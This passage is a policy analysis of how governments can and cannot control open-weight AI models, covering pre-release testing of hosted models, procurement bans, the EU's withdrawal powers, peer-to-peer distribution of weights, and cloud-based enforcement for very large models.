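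If the accounts are right, the government examines models that a company can withdraw but not open-weight models, which nobody can. This approach has some merit. The most capable US models are hosted, so testing them gives early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do, as NTIA recommended. A voluntary American program would also have had little influence over Z.ai or Moonshot. But early warning helps only if somebody acts on it, and the only step these accounts describe for an American company about to publish weights with the same abilities is a possible later review, which Xinhua mentions.

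Washington has not banned Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes narrower measures as of October, such as rules against government purchases. Such rules can keep a model out of federal offices, but they don't stop criminals from getting it elsewhere.

A government can't recall model weights once people have downloaded them, though it can order websites to remove the model, forbid companies to offer it and punish people who misuse it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order a provider to withdraw a model from the market. But the provider can't delete copies that other people hold, and those people can share them without using a website that a court could reach. Mistral AI itself published Mixtral through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

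Governments can restrict the use of a released model somewhat more easily if it is large. NTIA points out that very large models usually run in commercial data centers, where a government can identify the operator and give it orders. If several governments told cloud companies to stop running GLM-5.3, most people would have trouble using the full model, which is far too large for a home computer. The same order would have little effect on gpt-oss-20b, because its users can run it at home.
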